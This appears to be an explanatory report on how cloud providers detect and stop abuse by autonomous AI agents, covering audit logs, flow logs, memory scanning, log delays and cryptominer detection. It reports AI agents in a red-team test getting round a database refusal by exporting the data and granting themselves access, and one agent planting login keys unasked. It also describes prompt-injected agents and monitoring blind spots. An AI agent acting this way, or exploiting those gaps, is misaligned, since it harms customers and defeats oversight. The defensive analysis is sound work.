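# Can cloud platforms detect and stop abuse by autonomous AI agents?

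## How clouds are built and what counts as abuse by an AI agent

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud owns the buildings and machines. Customers order processing power, storage and databases, usually get them within minutes, and pay for what they use. Thieves also want this computing power, and since at least 2017 the large providers have sold or built in systems to detect its theft.

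Clouds now have a new kind of user, the AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it chooses and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. The monitoring that providers built against thieves seems able to detect and stop some of the agents that misuse a cloud. An agent that mines cryptocurrency on someone else's machines, or uses them to attack strangers, leaves much the same traces as a person doing so, and the older detectors should notice. An agent that signs in with valid credentials and reads data they give access to leaves far less evidence for those detectors to use. Even when a provider detects an agent, it may not stop it in time.

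### From the physical machine to the sandbox

Every cloud runs on physical machines in data centres, and most customers share a machine with others. A program called the hypervisor divides each machine into several virtual machines and keeps them apart, so that two companies can use the same hardware without seeing each other's work. A virtual machine looks to its user like a complete computer, with its own operating system and disk. Providers also separate customers' networks. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon EC2* defines a virtual private cloud as a virtual network in the customer's own isolated area.

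The hypervisor lets the provider inspect virtual machines from the outside, which the customer cannot do. Peacock, in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, describes how Google Cloud uses it to scan the memory of virtual machines for malicious software without installing a monitoring program inside them. An intruder who controls a virtual machine can often switch off a monitor running inside it, but the hypervisor is much harder to reach. However, Google does not scan machines that use its Confidential Computing option, which encrypts memory.

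A container is a lighter package that holds one application and the files it needs, and shares an operating system with other containers on the same machine. A serverless function is a piece of code that the provider runs on demand, on machines the customer neither sees nor manages. A shop might use one to shrink each photograph that a seller uploads. Google Cloud's *H2 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024) points out that such code runs in short-lived containers, so an intruder has no lasting machine to occupy. Investigators also have less to examine afterwards.

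By default, Google runs its functions in a sandbox, an isolated and usually short-lived environment for untrusted code. Sandboxes are especially important for AI agents because an agent often writes a program and runs it before anyone has read it.

### Identities and the control plane

Customers order these machines and functions through an interface called the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* lists its actions as creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources, and gives the launch of a virtual machine as an example. The work that the resources then do belongs to the data plane. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a customer who creates a virtual machine through the control plane, then opens its desktop and works on it through the data plane. A thief who wants fifty new machines therefore has to use the control plane, but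 one who copies files from an existing storage account may never need to.

Every call to the control plane comes from a cloud identity, which is a user, a role or a service account (an identity for a program), and carries a credential for that identity. The provider checks whether the credential is valid and whether the identity has permission for the action, then carries out or refuses the request. This check establishes which identity is calling but cannot establish who is holding the credential.

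Someone who steals an identity's credential can do whatever that identity is allowed to do. The photograph-shrinking function needs to read one storage folder and write to another. But according to Google Cloud, its functions used a default service account with the "editor" role, which covers almost everything in a customer's project. An attacker who found a flaw in the function's code and took its credential could list every storage folder in the project and fetch the contents. Google has since stopped granting that role automatically for new customer organisations.

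Attackers usually get in by misusing identities, at least in the intrusions that professional investigators see. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled in the second half of 2025. Across all the major clouds and online software services, attackers got in through identity problems such as phishing, stolen keys and compromised partners in 83% of those cases. But in the report's figures for Google Cloud alone, they got in through vulnerable software in 44.5% of incidents and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2%. An intruder who enters through a software flaw often looks for a credential next.

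### Three ways an agent can abuse a cloud

According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an agent receives an objective, then plans, acts through external tools and evaluates the result, repeating until it meets the goal. Clouds suit this way of working because a program can use commands to do everything a person can do by clicking, and can also look up what the cloud contains and who is allowed to do what.

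To test how well AI agents can attack a cloud, Unit 42 built a team of them, one supervisor and three specialists, and released it in an isolated Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses. The only instruction was to get sensitive data out of a database. The agents found a way in and obtained a service account's credential. When the database refused them access, they exported its contents to a new storage folder and gave themselves permission to read it. They also got stuck in loops, spending long stretches on irrelevant addresses, and people had to intervene. For this reason, a workable definition of an agent-driven intrusion is unauthorised access to computer systems in which an AI agent chooses and executes most, but not necessarily all, of the steps.

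Abuse by agents comes in three cases, and they differ in who is in a position to notice.

With **stolen credentials**, an outsider's agent works inside a customer's account. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that one intruder broke into an organisation's cloud and set up agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The customer in such a case is a victim with records to search, a bill to query and good reason to complain.

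An AI agent, or the person operating it, can open its own cloud account, perhaps under a false name, and work from there. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, describes a recent trend among attackers in general of registering their own legitimate cloud resources for use in attacks. The practice is older than AI agents. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) describes fraudsters who got free computing through trial projects and start-up credits for fake companies, then moved to another Google programme as soon as the abuse team caught up with them. No honest customer uses such an account, so it is left to the provider or whoever the account attacks to raise the alarm.

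An **overreaching agent** is a customer's own agent that exceeds its task. Sometimes an outsider causes this by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a means of exploring and spreading through the company's network. An agent may also exceed its task unprompted. One of Unit 42's agents planted login keys on a machine to keep its access, which nobody had asked it to do. Unit 42 had built that agent to attack, so this is weak evidence about an office assistant, but it shows that an agent can add its own steps in pursuit of a goal. Overreach is the hardest case to detect from outside because the account, the credential and the agent are all genuine.

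The cases can overlap. An outsider who hijacks a customer's agent with planted instructions is an intruder in the ordinary sense, but the case belongs with overreaching agents because the agent acts under the identity its owner gave it and the outsider doesn't need to steal a credential.

### Prevention, detection and stopping

A provider or customer can prevent abuse, detect it or stop it, though security marketing tends to blur the three. For the photograph-shrinking function, prevention means denying it the editor role, so that a thief who takes its credential can reach only two folders. Detection means raising an alert when its service account is used from an unfamiliar internet address or to reach data the function has never needed, a check that Google Cloud recommends. Stopping means that a person or program then revokes the credential, shuts the machine down or suspends the account.

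An alert that nobody acts on counts only as detection. The intruder's credential still works, and the alert is mainly useful to whoever reconstructs the theft later. If agents can harvest thousands of credentials in under six hours, an alert sent on Friday evening and read on Monday comes too late to stop them. Unit 42 argues that containment has to happen in seconds. Its parent company sells automated defences and so has an interest in saying this, but the six-hour case also suggests that containment has to be fast.

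Letting the software shut down everything it finds suspicious is risky because detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert raised on legitimate activity, as when a bank blocks a card because its owner bought dinner on holiday. A missed detection is abuse that raises no alert, as when a thief uses the card for groceries at the owner's usual supermarket and the bank lets the payment through. Stricter rules stop more thieves but also block more travellers, and looser rules do the reverse.

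A cloud has so many accounts that even an accurate detector flags many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are being abused, and a detector that catches 99% of the abused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (The numbers are invented, and the error rates are optimistic.) The detector raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. A provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off about a hundred honest customers for each abuser, and some of those customers run hospitals or payment systems. The case for automatic shutdown is therefore strong only where a signal is very rarely wrong.

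### Why the detectors look for miners and botnets

Cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on computing power that someone else pays for, is one of the clearer signals of abuse because it keeps processors busy for hours or days and runs recognisable software. For years, it was also the main thing intruders did with cloud machines.

Google Cloud's 2021 report examined 50 recently compromised virtual machines on its platform and found that 86% mined cryptocurrency, 10% scanned the internet for vulnerable systems and 8% attacked other targets. Anvilogic's *Google Cloud Threat Horizons* (2021) lists the less common uses: 6% hosted malware, 2% took part in denial-of-service attacks as bots and 2% sent spam. The shares add up to more than 100% because some machines did several of these things. The sample is small, and the last two figures represent one machine each. According to ITPro's *Compromised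 Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*, Google's analysts concluded that attackers were scanning its whole range of addresses rather than targeting particular customers. Mining suits this approach because an attacker can make money from a machine's processor without knowing whose machine it is. The quickest compromise came less than 30 minutes after the machine started.

Providers built their detection tools for that attacker. AWS's *Announcing Amazon GuardDuty* (2017) gave two examples of what the new detection service would catch: hijacked machines mining bitcoin, and an attacker scanning web servers for known flaws. When Amazon extended the service to serverless functions in 2023, its example was again mining. Peacock cited the 86% figure when announcing Google's memory scanner, which at first detected only mining. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview*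 now also lists rootkits, malware that hides deep in the operating system, but it still lists mining first.

Botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines controlled over a command-and-control channel, gave providers a different reason to act. Their victims are mostly outsiders, who see the attack coming from the provider's addresses. In Google Cloud's *H1 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024), which covers 2023, intruders tried to infect third parties in more than a quarter of incidents, while mining made up 65.4% of the recorded impacts. Mining fell to 58.8% in the first half of 2024.

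The current figure looks like a reversal, as Google Cloud reports that intruders went after data in 73% of Mandiant's cloud cases from the second half of 2025. Only 5% involved the hijacking of cloud resources. The report's examples of hijacking are phishing pages and scam text messages, and it has no separate category for cryptocurrency mining. In 45% of cases, the intruders took data and had made no extortion demand by the time investigators arrived. One group linked to Iran kept its access to a victim for more than two years.

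The 73% can't be compared directly with 2021, because companies call in Mandiant for serious breaches on any cloud, and few would do so over a miner on a forgotten test machine. It therefore overstates how far ordinary abuse has changed. Attackers still install miners, and Google saw miners arrive within about 48 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, in December 2025. The security company Wiz counted more than 60 campaigns exploiting the flaw within a week. Expert Insights' *80% of Cloud Breaches Traced to Vulnerabilities, Secrets, and Misconfigurations* reports that 40% of those campaigns involved mining, 21% installed backdoors and 18% stole credentials. Mining is probably still the most common thing that indiscriminate attackers do with a cloud machine, but the breaches that hurt companies most involve data.

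AI agents can serve either kind of attacker. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) found that in 2025 attackers used AI to speed up familiar techniques but had not replaced them. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. If the techniques stay familiar, an agent that mines cryptocurrency will face detectors built on years of experience. But an agent that uses a valid credential to copy a customer database needs little processing power and may never make a request that the provider has grounds to refuse.

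## What providers and customers can see

Detecting such a copy depends first on whether it was recorded. Clouds can produce extensive telemetry (records of their own activity), but providers don't turn all of it on. By default, the three large providers log nearly every change that a customer's identities make to cloud resources, but few of the times those identities read data. A thief who copies files may therefore leave no log entries that the customer can look up, although launching fifty machines would leave some.

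### The control-plane log

The control-plane logs are CloudTrail on AWS, the activity log on Azure, and the Admin Activity audit log on Google Cloud. All three work without any set-up. AWS lets customers search the last 90 days of management events, its term for control-plane calls, for free. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* lists the same free period for Azure.

Intruders cannot easily switch these logs off. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot disable Admin Activity entries, and Azure customers cannot change or delete theirs. AWS keeps events for 90 days, and customers who want to keep them longer set up a "trail", which copies them to a storage folder. An intruder with enough permission can delete the trail, but AWS keeps recording the 90-day history. That history displays one region (a group of data centres) at a time, so someone who checks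 only the usual region will miss machines launched in another.

In an incident-response guide for customers, AWS prints an annotated record of someone using a console password to start mining machines. The tool was CloudFormation, a service that creates a whole group of resources, or "stack", from one template. The role in the record is called WSParticipantRole, which suggests a training workshop rather than a real victim, but the format is the same. Simplified, the record contains:

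| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | 23 September 2025, 18:07:12 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
| userIdentity | Role WSParticipantRole | The cloud identity whose credential authorised the call |
| mfaAuthenticated | false | The session began without a second login factor |
| eventSource | CloudFormation | The service that received the request |
| eventName | CreateStack | The requested action |
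| awsRegion | us-east-1 | The region that received the request |
| userAgent | AWS command-line tool, in CloudShell | The client software, here a terminal inside the browser |
| requestParameters | Stack name "CRYPTO", plus network identifiers | The details of the request |
| responseElements | Identifier of the new stack | AWS carried the request out |

A full record usually also gives the caller's internet address and, if AWS refused the request, the error. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists several dozen fields. Investigators learn most by comparing entries. The session in the example had begun only 50 seconds before the call, which AWS takes as a sign that the intruder had a prepared script.

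No log field records whether a person, a script or an AI agent chose the action. An agent that runs a command in AWS's command-line tool leaves the same userAgent value as an engineer who types it. The invokedBy field helps a little, because AWS fills it in only when one of its own services makes the call for the customer. An investigator may therefore be able to distinguish a company's own agent, running through an AWS service, from someone using a stolen credential directly.

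The control-plane log also doesn't record what a resource does after it is created. If the thief had named the stack "web-frontend", nothing in this entry would have pointed to mining.

### Why so many reads go unrecorded

Opening a file in cloud storage is a data-plane action, which AWS calls a "data event". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail logs data events only if the customer names the kinds of resource to watch. Azure's resource logs, which cover actions such as fetching a stored password, are also off by default. Google's Data Access logs are off by default too, except for BigQuery, its data warehouse.

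The main reason is volume. A web shop may create a dozen machines in a month but serve a billion product photographs in a day, and each photograph served is a read. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so recording a billion reads costs $1,000, excluding log storage and searches. Price is no obstacle for a folder of payroll files, where recording ten million reads would cost $10. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events wherever they store sensitive or business-critical data. This works only if customers know where that data is and set up logging before a theft.

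In another case from AWS's incident-response guide, an intruder listed the contents of a storage folder and, 14 minutes later, deleted three important files within 13 seconds. CloudTrail held no events from the session in between, and AWS treats the interval as time the intruder spent preparing. But the storage service's own access log, which customers must also switch on, showed the intruder copying two of the files about three minutes after the listing. An investigator with only CloudTrail's default events might have concluded that this was sabotage and missed the theft.

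Services built for AI agents have the same defaults. Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. AWS classes calls to its code interpreter, browser and runtime as data events, so CloudTrail doesn't record them unless the customer changes the settings. Google Cloud's servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools, write to the Data Access log, which the customer has to enable.

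The text that passes between an agent and its model is even harder to recover. In a third AWS case, an intruder used a web server's stolen credential to call a language model. CloudTrail recorded the call, the model's name and the size of the exchange, which was 944 tokens (words or parts of words) in and 126 out. Prompts and replies go to a separate invocation log, and AWS warns that nobody can recover them if that log was off. When a company's own agent oversteps its task, that text would often be the best evidence of why.

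Some reads leave no log entry even when the customer has turned on all audit logging. Google Cloud writes no audit logs for public resources, to protect visitors' identities. When someone without permission tries to read a private resource, the customer can see the attempt, but Google may hide the caller's email address unless the caller is a service account.

### Network flows and DNS queries

A flow record is like a line on an itemised phone bill. It gives the addresses at both ends, the ports, the number of packets and bytes, the time window and whether the network's rules allowed the traffic, but none of the content. Customers have to create flow logs and pay to publish them, according to AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs*.

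Flow records are good at exposing a large transfer to an unknown address, but much weaker when the data goes to another part of the same cloud. When a machine uploads files to Amazon's storage service, the record shows the service's address, whether the storage folder belongs to the customer or to a thief. Some copies never cross the customer's network. When Unit 42's test agents exported a database to a new storage folder, the data could have moved between two Google services, which would leave no flow record.

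AWS's *Flow log limitations* also lists traffic that flow logs leave out, including traffic between a machine and its metadata service, an internal address where programs on the machine get their credentials. The intruder in the language-model case got the web server's credential by tricking the web application into requesting it from this service, so a flow log would not have shown the theft. AWS may also skip some records when it runs short of capacity.

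DNS logs add names to these addresses. Before a program connects to a website, it normally queries a DNS server to translate the site's name into a numerical address. The log records the name, the time, the machine that sent the query and the response. The name is useful because thousands of harmless sites can share an address with a malicious one. The log can't show what the program did after it connected.

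GuardDuty, AWS's paid detection service, works even for customers who have set up neither log. It reads its own copies of CloudTrail management events, flow records and DNS queries, according to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, so an intruder can't interrupt it by deleting the customer's logs. But GuardDuty keeps only the fields it needs and does not give the customer the flow records. A customer who relies on it alone may get an alert about one suspicious connection but have no log of the other connections.

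GuardDuty can read a machine's DNS queries only if they go to AWS's own DNS servers, as they do by default. Flow logs omit those queries but include traffic to other DNS servers. A customer with both sources could notice that a machine had suddenly started using an outside DNS server, but could not see which names it was looking up.

### Looking inside the machine

None of these records shows which programs a machine is running. To find that out, someone has to inspect the machine itself, either from the hypervisor underneath it or with a sensor inside it.

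Google's memory scanner, VM Threat Detection, works from the hypervisor, which assigns each virtual machine a portion of the physical machine's memory and can read that portion directly. The hypervisor gets only raw bytes, without the labels that the operating system would supply. According to Google Cloud, to find miners, the service examines the names of applications, the processor time each process uses, information about the machine code being executed, and hashes of memory pages (short fingerprints that change if the data changes). It compares these with the signatures of known mining software. To find rootkits, it works out which operating system is running, locates the core of that system in memory and checks its fingerprint against the expected one.

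Google scans each virtual machine's memory when the machine is created and then every 30 minutes, without pausing the machine or using its processor time. It also copies the disks and checks the copies for known malware at least once a day. Customers get the findings through Security Command Center, Google's security dashboard, including the name of the responsible process where Google can identify it. Organisations that pay for the Premium tier get the scans automatically.

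Memory scans can miss a program that starts and finishes between two scans. The service also has limited coverage of miners on Windows, and it cannot scan Arm-based machines or disks that customers encrypt with keys they manage.

Google's current documentation still excludes Confidential VMs as well. The processor on these machines encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that the hypervisor does not have. At best, the hypervisor can copy encrypted bytes, whose fingerprints won't match any in Google's collection. Customers choose these machines partly so that they don't have to trust the provider with their data, but a thief who starts one with a stolen credential gets the same protection.

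Signatures are less likely to catch an AI agent than a cryptocurrency miner. An agent may be only a few hundred lines of ordinary code that send requests to a model hosted elsewhere, and in memory it would probably look like many legitimate programs.

A sensor inside the machine gives more detail. This small program reports which processes start, which files they open and which connections they make. AWS's description of GuardDuty says the service can use one on virtual machines and in containers. If an AI agent runs on the machine, the sensor's records could include the series of commands the agent issued, which no other source here provides. But the customer has to enable this monitoring, and it can't detect an agent that runs on the intruder's own computer and calls the control plane with a stolen credential.

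### Bills and quotas

The bill is the only record that every paying customer receives and usually reads. In AWS's mining example, the finance team noticed an unexplained rise in computing charges before anyone opened the log. A bill lists the service, region, quantity and price, but not who ran up the charge.

A bill can also alert customers very late. AWS observes that when a faulty script starts making huge numbers of API calls, customers often notice only at the end of the month. AWS sells an earlier warning, CloudTrail Insights, which compares the number of calls in an account with its usual pattern. Neither the bill nor CloudTrail Insights is much help against data theft, because copying a 50-gigabyte database typically adds only a few dollars to the bill.

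Quotas, the provider's caps on how much of a resource an account may use at once, produce a signal sooner. A thief who requests more machines than the quota allows gets an error, which appears in the control-plane log. The thief can ask for a higher quota, but then the provider has a request to examine. An agent that stays within the quota produces no such signal.

### Functions and sandboxes

Customers lose several of these sources when they use serverless functions. The owner of the photograph-shrinking function has no machine on which to install a sensor, and the container that ran the code may be gone before anyone investigates. Google's memory scanner doesn't help here because it covers only customers' virtual machines.

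AWS classes each run of a function as a data event. If the customer has enabled logging for these events, AWS records which function ran, when, and which identity called it, but not what the code did next. If an intruder uploads a malicious photograph that exploits a flaw in the code, the entry looks like that of any other upload. The intrusion becomes visible when the function does something that another log covers, such as using its credential to list every storage folder.

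The provider knows more about a function's network traffic than the customer does. Unless the customer has connected the function to its own virtual network, the traffic leaves from provider-owned addresses that many customers share, and the customer's flow logs don't include it. AWS has records of this traffic, and according to AWS, an optional part of GuardDuty called Lambda Protection (Lambda is AWS's function service) analyses them for all of an account's functions. If a function attacks a company's website, the company can report an address and a time, but because customers share addresses, only the provider can work out which customer was responsible.

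Google's audit logs conceal some internal addresses too. According to Google Cloud, a call from one of its services to another appears with the address "private". A call from a virtual machine that has no external address and belongs to a different organisation appears as "gce-internal-ip". Google recommends raising an alert when a service account is used from an unfamiliar internet address, but such an alert is of little use for these entries because they don't show the actual address.

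Abuse is also harder to spot in sandboxes for AI agents because they normally run unknown programs, which would be alarming on a web server. With the right data events enabled, CloudTrail records calls to AgentCore's code interpreter, but these entries don't show every process that the code starts inside it.

The provider can fill part of this gap by supplying the sensor. AWS says GuardDuty can analyse activity inside services including Fargate, which runs containers on machines the customer doesn't manage.

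### How late the records arrive

Even a complete record is of limited use if it arrives after the damage. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers a log entry about five minutes after the call on average, but AWS does not guarantee this.

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, checked the figure by comparing each event's time stamp with the time its file reached storage. The data covered one week in the accounts of Cox's company, Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox could find nothing unusual about the very late events.

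Cox proposes that the first event in a region starts a five-minute timer, and that CloudTrail collects whatever else arrives in that time and then writes everything to one file. Events that arrive evenly over five minutes would wait two and a half minutes on average, which matches the measurement. In a quiet region, a lone event would start the timer itself and wait the full five minutes, which is what Cox found in the company's least-used region. The numbers come from one company in 2023, so they indicate the rough size of the delay, but other accounts may differ.

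Flow records take longer because AWS first adds up the traffic over an interval, which by default lasts up to ten minutes. Machines built on AWS's newer Nitro hardware always use one minute or less. AWS then takes about five minutes to deliver the records to its monitoring service, or about ten to deliver them to storage, according to an answer on its question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post. A connection therefore typically shows up in storage within about 20 minutes of starting.

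| Source | Typical delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail, delivered to storage | 2.5 to 5 minutes on average | Cox; AWS |
| Azure activity log | 3 to 20 minutes | Microsoft |
| Azure resource logs | 3 to 10 minutes | Microsoft |
| AWS flow logs | Up to 10 minutes to collect, then 5 to 10 to deliver | AWS re:Post |
| Google memory scan | Up to 30 minutes until the next scan | Google Cloud |
| Google disk scan | Up to a day until the next scan | Google Cloud |

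Most of these figures measure only the time until a log entry appears, and an entry becomes a finding only when a detection rule runs on it. GuardDuty uses its own stream instead of waiting for the customer's log files, so Cox's measurements don't show how quickly it raises an alert. With Google's memory scanner, most of the delay is probably the wait for the next scan. A miner that starts just after one scan can run for almost half an hour before the next.

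Microsoft warns that logs from Entra, its identity service, can take up to three days to appear when a customer first starts sending them to an analysis workspace. A company that sets this up during an incident may get little use from the logs until the incident is over.

In AWS's deletion case, the intruder deleted the three files in 13 seconds, so a log entry about the first deletion could not have arrived in time to save the third. But the intruder had started copying files 11 minutes earlier. If the customer had been logging reads and copies, an alert five minutes after the first copy would have left about six minutes to revoke the credential, which was enough time to save the originals. The intruder would still have had copies of two of them.

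### What providers may look at

A cloud provider has the technical means to learn more about its customers' machines than it does. Privacy promises, contracts and data-protection law limit what it may inspect, and few customers would store medical records or trade secrets with a provider that read them freely.

Google's memory scanner shows how a provider can inspect content within such limits. Peacock presented it at launch as an opt-in service, but the scans are now on for Premium customers unless they turn them off. Google Cloud states that automated systems process the data and analyse only what they need to detect threats. The scans run in the machine's region, but Google may store the findings elsewhere. Google also offers a separate log, called Access Transparency, so that customers can check on its employees' access to their content.

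Cloud contracts generally allow a provider to handle customer content only to deliver the service, follow the customer's instructions or obey the law. European data-protection law has a similar rule for companies that process personal data on a customer's behalf. These rules don't prevent a provider from protecting its own systems, but they make it risky to search files or prompts without a specific reason. Providers therefore have good reason to prefer records of activity, such as who made which API calls and how much data moved, over the content itself.

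This preference matters most when abusers open their own accounts, because they will not subscribe to a memory scanner or switch on data events. The provider still has control-plane calls, traffic volumes, processor use, payment details, and any complaints from people attacked through the account.

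## Detecting cryptomining and other theft of computing power

Cryptomining is easier to detect than most cloud abuse because a miner has to compute almost constantly and stay in touch with a mining pool, and both activities are conspicuous. A monitor on the machine can look for the computing, which consists of feeding slightly different inputs into a fixed formula (a hash function) until an output falls below a target. A single machine would almost never find a winning output, so miners rely on the pool, a server that divides the work among many computers and shares out the reward. A network monitor can look for communication with that server.

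Honest customers also have little reason to mine in a cloud, because mining on rented machines earns less than the rent, according to 2023 figures from Microsoft. It is profitable only if someone else pays the bill, so any mining a detector finds is probably theft.

### From a stolen credential to a running miner

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a series of such thefts from start to finish. The campaign began on 2 November 2025 and used valid credentials for customers' accounts. GuardDuty's engineers realised the cases were connected when they saw similar techniques in several accounts, a comparison no single customer could have made. The campaign was still running when The Hacker News (2025) reported on it in December.

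The intruder worked from an outside hosting company, using credentials with almost an administrator's permissions. The intruder first looked up each account's quotas to learn how many machines it could launch, then tested the launch command several times with AWS's "dry run" option. This option checks whether the caller has permission but launches nothing, so the test costs nothing and leaves no new machine for the owner to notice. The intruder then launched miners on EC2, which rents out virtual machines, and ECS, which runs containers. The miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder's first access.

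| Step | What the intruder did | What could raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Used a stolen credential from an unfamiliar network and location | GuardDuty's "AnomalousBehavior" findings |
| Quota check | Looked up quotas and made dry-run launches | The same findings, or the customer's own rule for dry runs in CloudTrail |
| Machine creation | Created container clusters and groups of virtual machines | "AnomalousBehavior" findings for calls unusual in that account |
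| Miner start | Ran mining software on the new machines and containers | "CryptoMinerExecuted", if the customer has turned on GuardDuty's sensor |
| Pool connection | Contacted a pool through three related domain names | "BitcoinTool.B", which matches known mining domains and addresses |

GuardDuty also combined these signals into one critical alert. An employee who is travelling may sign in from an unfamiliar location, and a new project may need a new group of machines. An innocent explanation is much less likely when one identity produces both signals and its machines then look up a mining pool. For containers, the combined alert works only if the customer has turned on the sensor.

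The speed of the attack left people little time to respond. Given CloudTrail's usual delay, a rule that flagged dry runs might have warned a customer only a few minutes before the first miner started. AWS states that it alerted customers quickly, but doesn't give alert times, the number of victims or the total cost. Its account therefore shows that the detectors recognised the campaign, but not how much mining they prevented.

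The intruder also turned on termination protection, a setting that prevents accidental deletion, so a response script that deletes suspicious machines would fail until someone turned the setting off.

AWS found signs of Python scripts throughout the attack and does not mention an AI agent, but an agent taking the same steps would probably have triggered the same alerts.

### How detectors recognise a miner

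The simplest method is to check network connections against a list of known mining pools. Microsoft published the ten mining domains that it saw most often in hijacked Azure accounts, and regards a connection from a virtual machine to any pool as a strong sign of compromise. Checking the list takes little computation and should produce few false positives, because a web server does not need to connect to a mining pool. However, this method cannot detect connections to pools that are not on the list.

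Google's memory scanner looks for the mining program itself. Its comparison of memory fingerprints may miss a program that the thief has modified.

YARA rules, which describe patterns of bytes, are more tolerant of changes to a program. Google Cloud's *Execution* describes a finding based on patterns such as proof-of-work constants, the fixed numbers in the formula that a miner computes. A thief can rename the program and rewrite much of its code, but changing these numbers would produce wrong results, which the pool would reject.

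The finding includes the name of the matching rule. If Google recognises the core of the operating system, it also includes the program's location and the arguments it was started with. With a custom-built system, the customer may learn only which machine is affected. Google Cloud advises customers to contact the machine's owner and confirm that the program is a miner before terminating it. This is sensible because a program that only checks a cryptocurrency's transactions may contain the same constants as a miner.

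Another approach uses hardware performance counters (HPC), which are built into the processor and record events such as completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in fast memory. A miner repeats the same calculation, so its counts tend to form a steady pattern. Researchers have studied this since at least 2019, when *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* appeared. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that methods based on performance measurements need administrator rights on the machine, and that a miner can distort the measurements by slowing down or doing other work at the same time.

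Detectors can also look at how the account is using resources instead of looking for the miner itself. In one case, Microsoft watched an intruder create machines with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that suit both mining and AI, in one region after another over three hours. The user accounts had never created a machine before, the customer had never used GPUs, and the regions were unusual for that customer. In other cases, a user suddenly had many launches fail because they exceeded quotas. Some intruders had raised the quotas up to a month before launching anything, which would have given an attentive customer plenty of time to respond.

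### What throttling, encryption and private pools change

A miner can avoid attention by using only part of the processor. To test this, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran two common kinds of miner beside ordinary web servers and databases in *CryptoGuard*, and limited the miners' processor use. The throttled miners used about as much processor time as the ordinary programs, or less, so a simple threshold on processor use could not separate them. One miner also changed its process number every few seconds, which made it hard to terminate by hand.

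Park and colleagues' own detector records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and looks for patterns over time. One neural network identifies suspicious machines, and a second identifies the process responsible. In a test on 123 real mining programs from a 2022 collection, the two stages reached F1 scores of 96.12% and 92.26%. An F1 score combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of miners caught. If both were 92%, the second stage would miss eight miners in a hundred, and eight alerts in a hundred would be false. That is accurate enough to tell an administrator where to look, but rather weak for shutting down processes automatically. The sensor used only 0.06% of the processor's time on average.

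Encryption prevents network detectors from reading the mining instructions, but they can still see the size and timing of the messages. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on these features. They ran mining software for seven cryptocurrencies on a laboratory network, recorded the traffic, and added recordings of cryptojacking in browsers and by malware. For comparison, they used ordinary traffic from 25 users in a 2017 dataset. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 and identified the correct cryptocurrency 99.39% of the time.

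The test data contained roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, which makes any detector look better than it would in practice. Very few connections in a real cloud go to a mining pool, so even a detector with a small error rate would produce mostly false alerts.

For this reason, *CryptoCatch* has a second stage that contacts each suspicious address, imitates a mining program and checks whether the reply looks like a mining pool's. Shi and colleagues report that this brought the false-positive rate below 5%, compared with an industry average of around 30%. If the 5% is a share of legitimate connections, it's still far too high for a provider that handles billions of them.

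Private pools, which accept only certain users, and proxies, which relay traffic to a larger pool, make lists of known addresses less useful. The classifier should work better because it doesn't need the address. The second stage may not, because a private pool could ignore requests from unknown users and look like an ordinary server. A VPN, which carries all of a machine's traffic together in an encrypted tunnel, obscures the traffic pattern. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) reports false-positive rates under 1.5% for an earlier traffic classifier, with most of those errors confusing one cryptocurrency with another. That classifier worked best on traffic outside a VPN.

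A thief who launches their own machines and throttles mining to a fifth of full speed needs five times as many machines for the same income, and each launch adds an entry to the log and a charge to the bill. The intruder in the AWS campaign set the miner to use every processor core rather than throttling it.

A thief who throttles mining on a machine the victim already rents earns less but doesn't have to launch more machines. The mining doesn't appear on the bill either, because the customer usually pays the same hourly price whether the processor is busy or idle. According to Park and colleagues, one mining program, WatchDog, ran undetected for two years.

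### Mining in containers and functions

In the AWS campaign, the container miners ran on Fargate, so the customer had no machine to inspect. The intruder created dozens of clusters in an account, sometimes more than 50. In AWS's published example, the intruder requested ten copies of the miner with 16 processors each. Fifty clusters with the same settings would have used 8,000 processors, if the quota had allowed it.

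The request for processors is useful evidence because it appears in the control-plane log before the miner does anything. AWS recommends watching for unusual requests and scanning container images, the packages from which containers start. The miner's image had been on Docker Hub, a public library of container images, since 29 October, and had more than 100,000 downloads by the time Docker Hub removed it. One account can download the same image many times, so the download count doesn't show how many victims there were.

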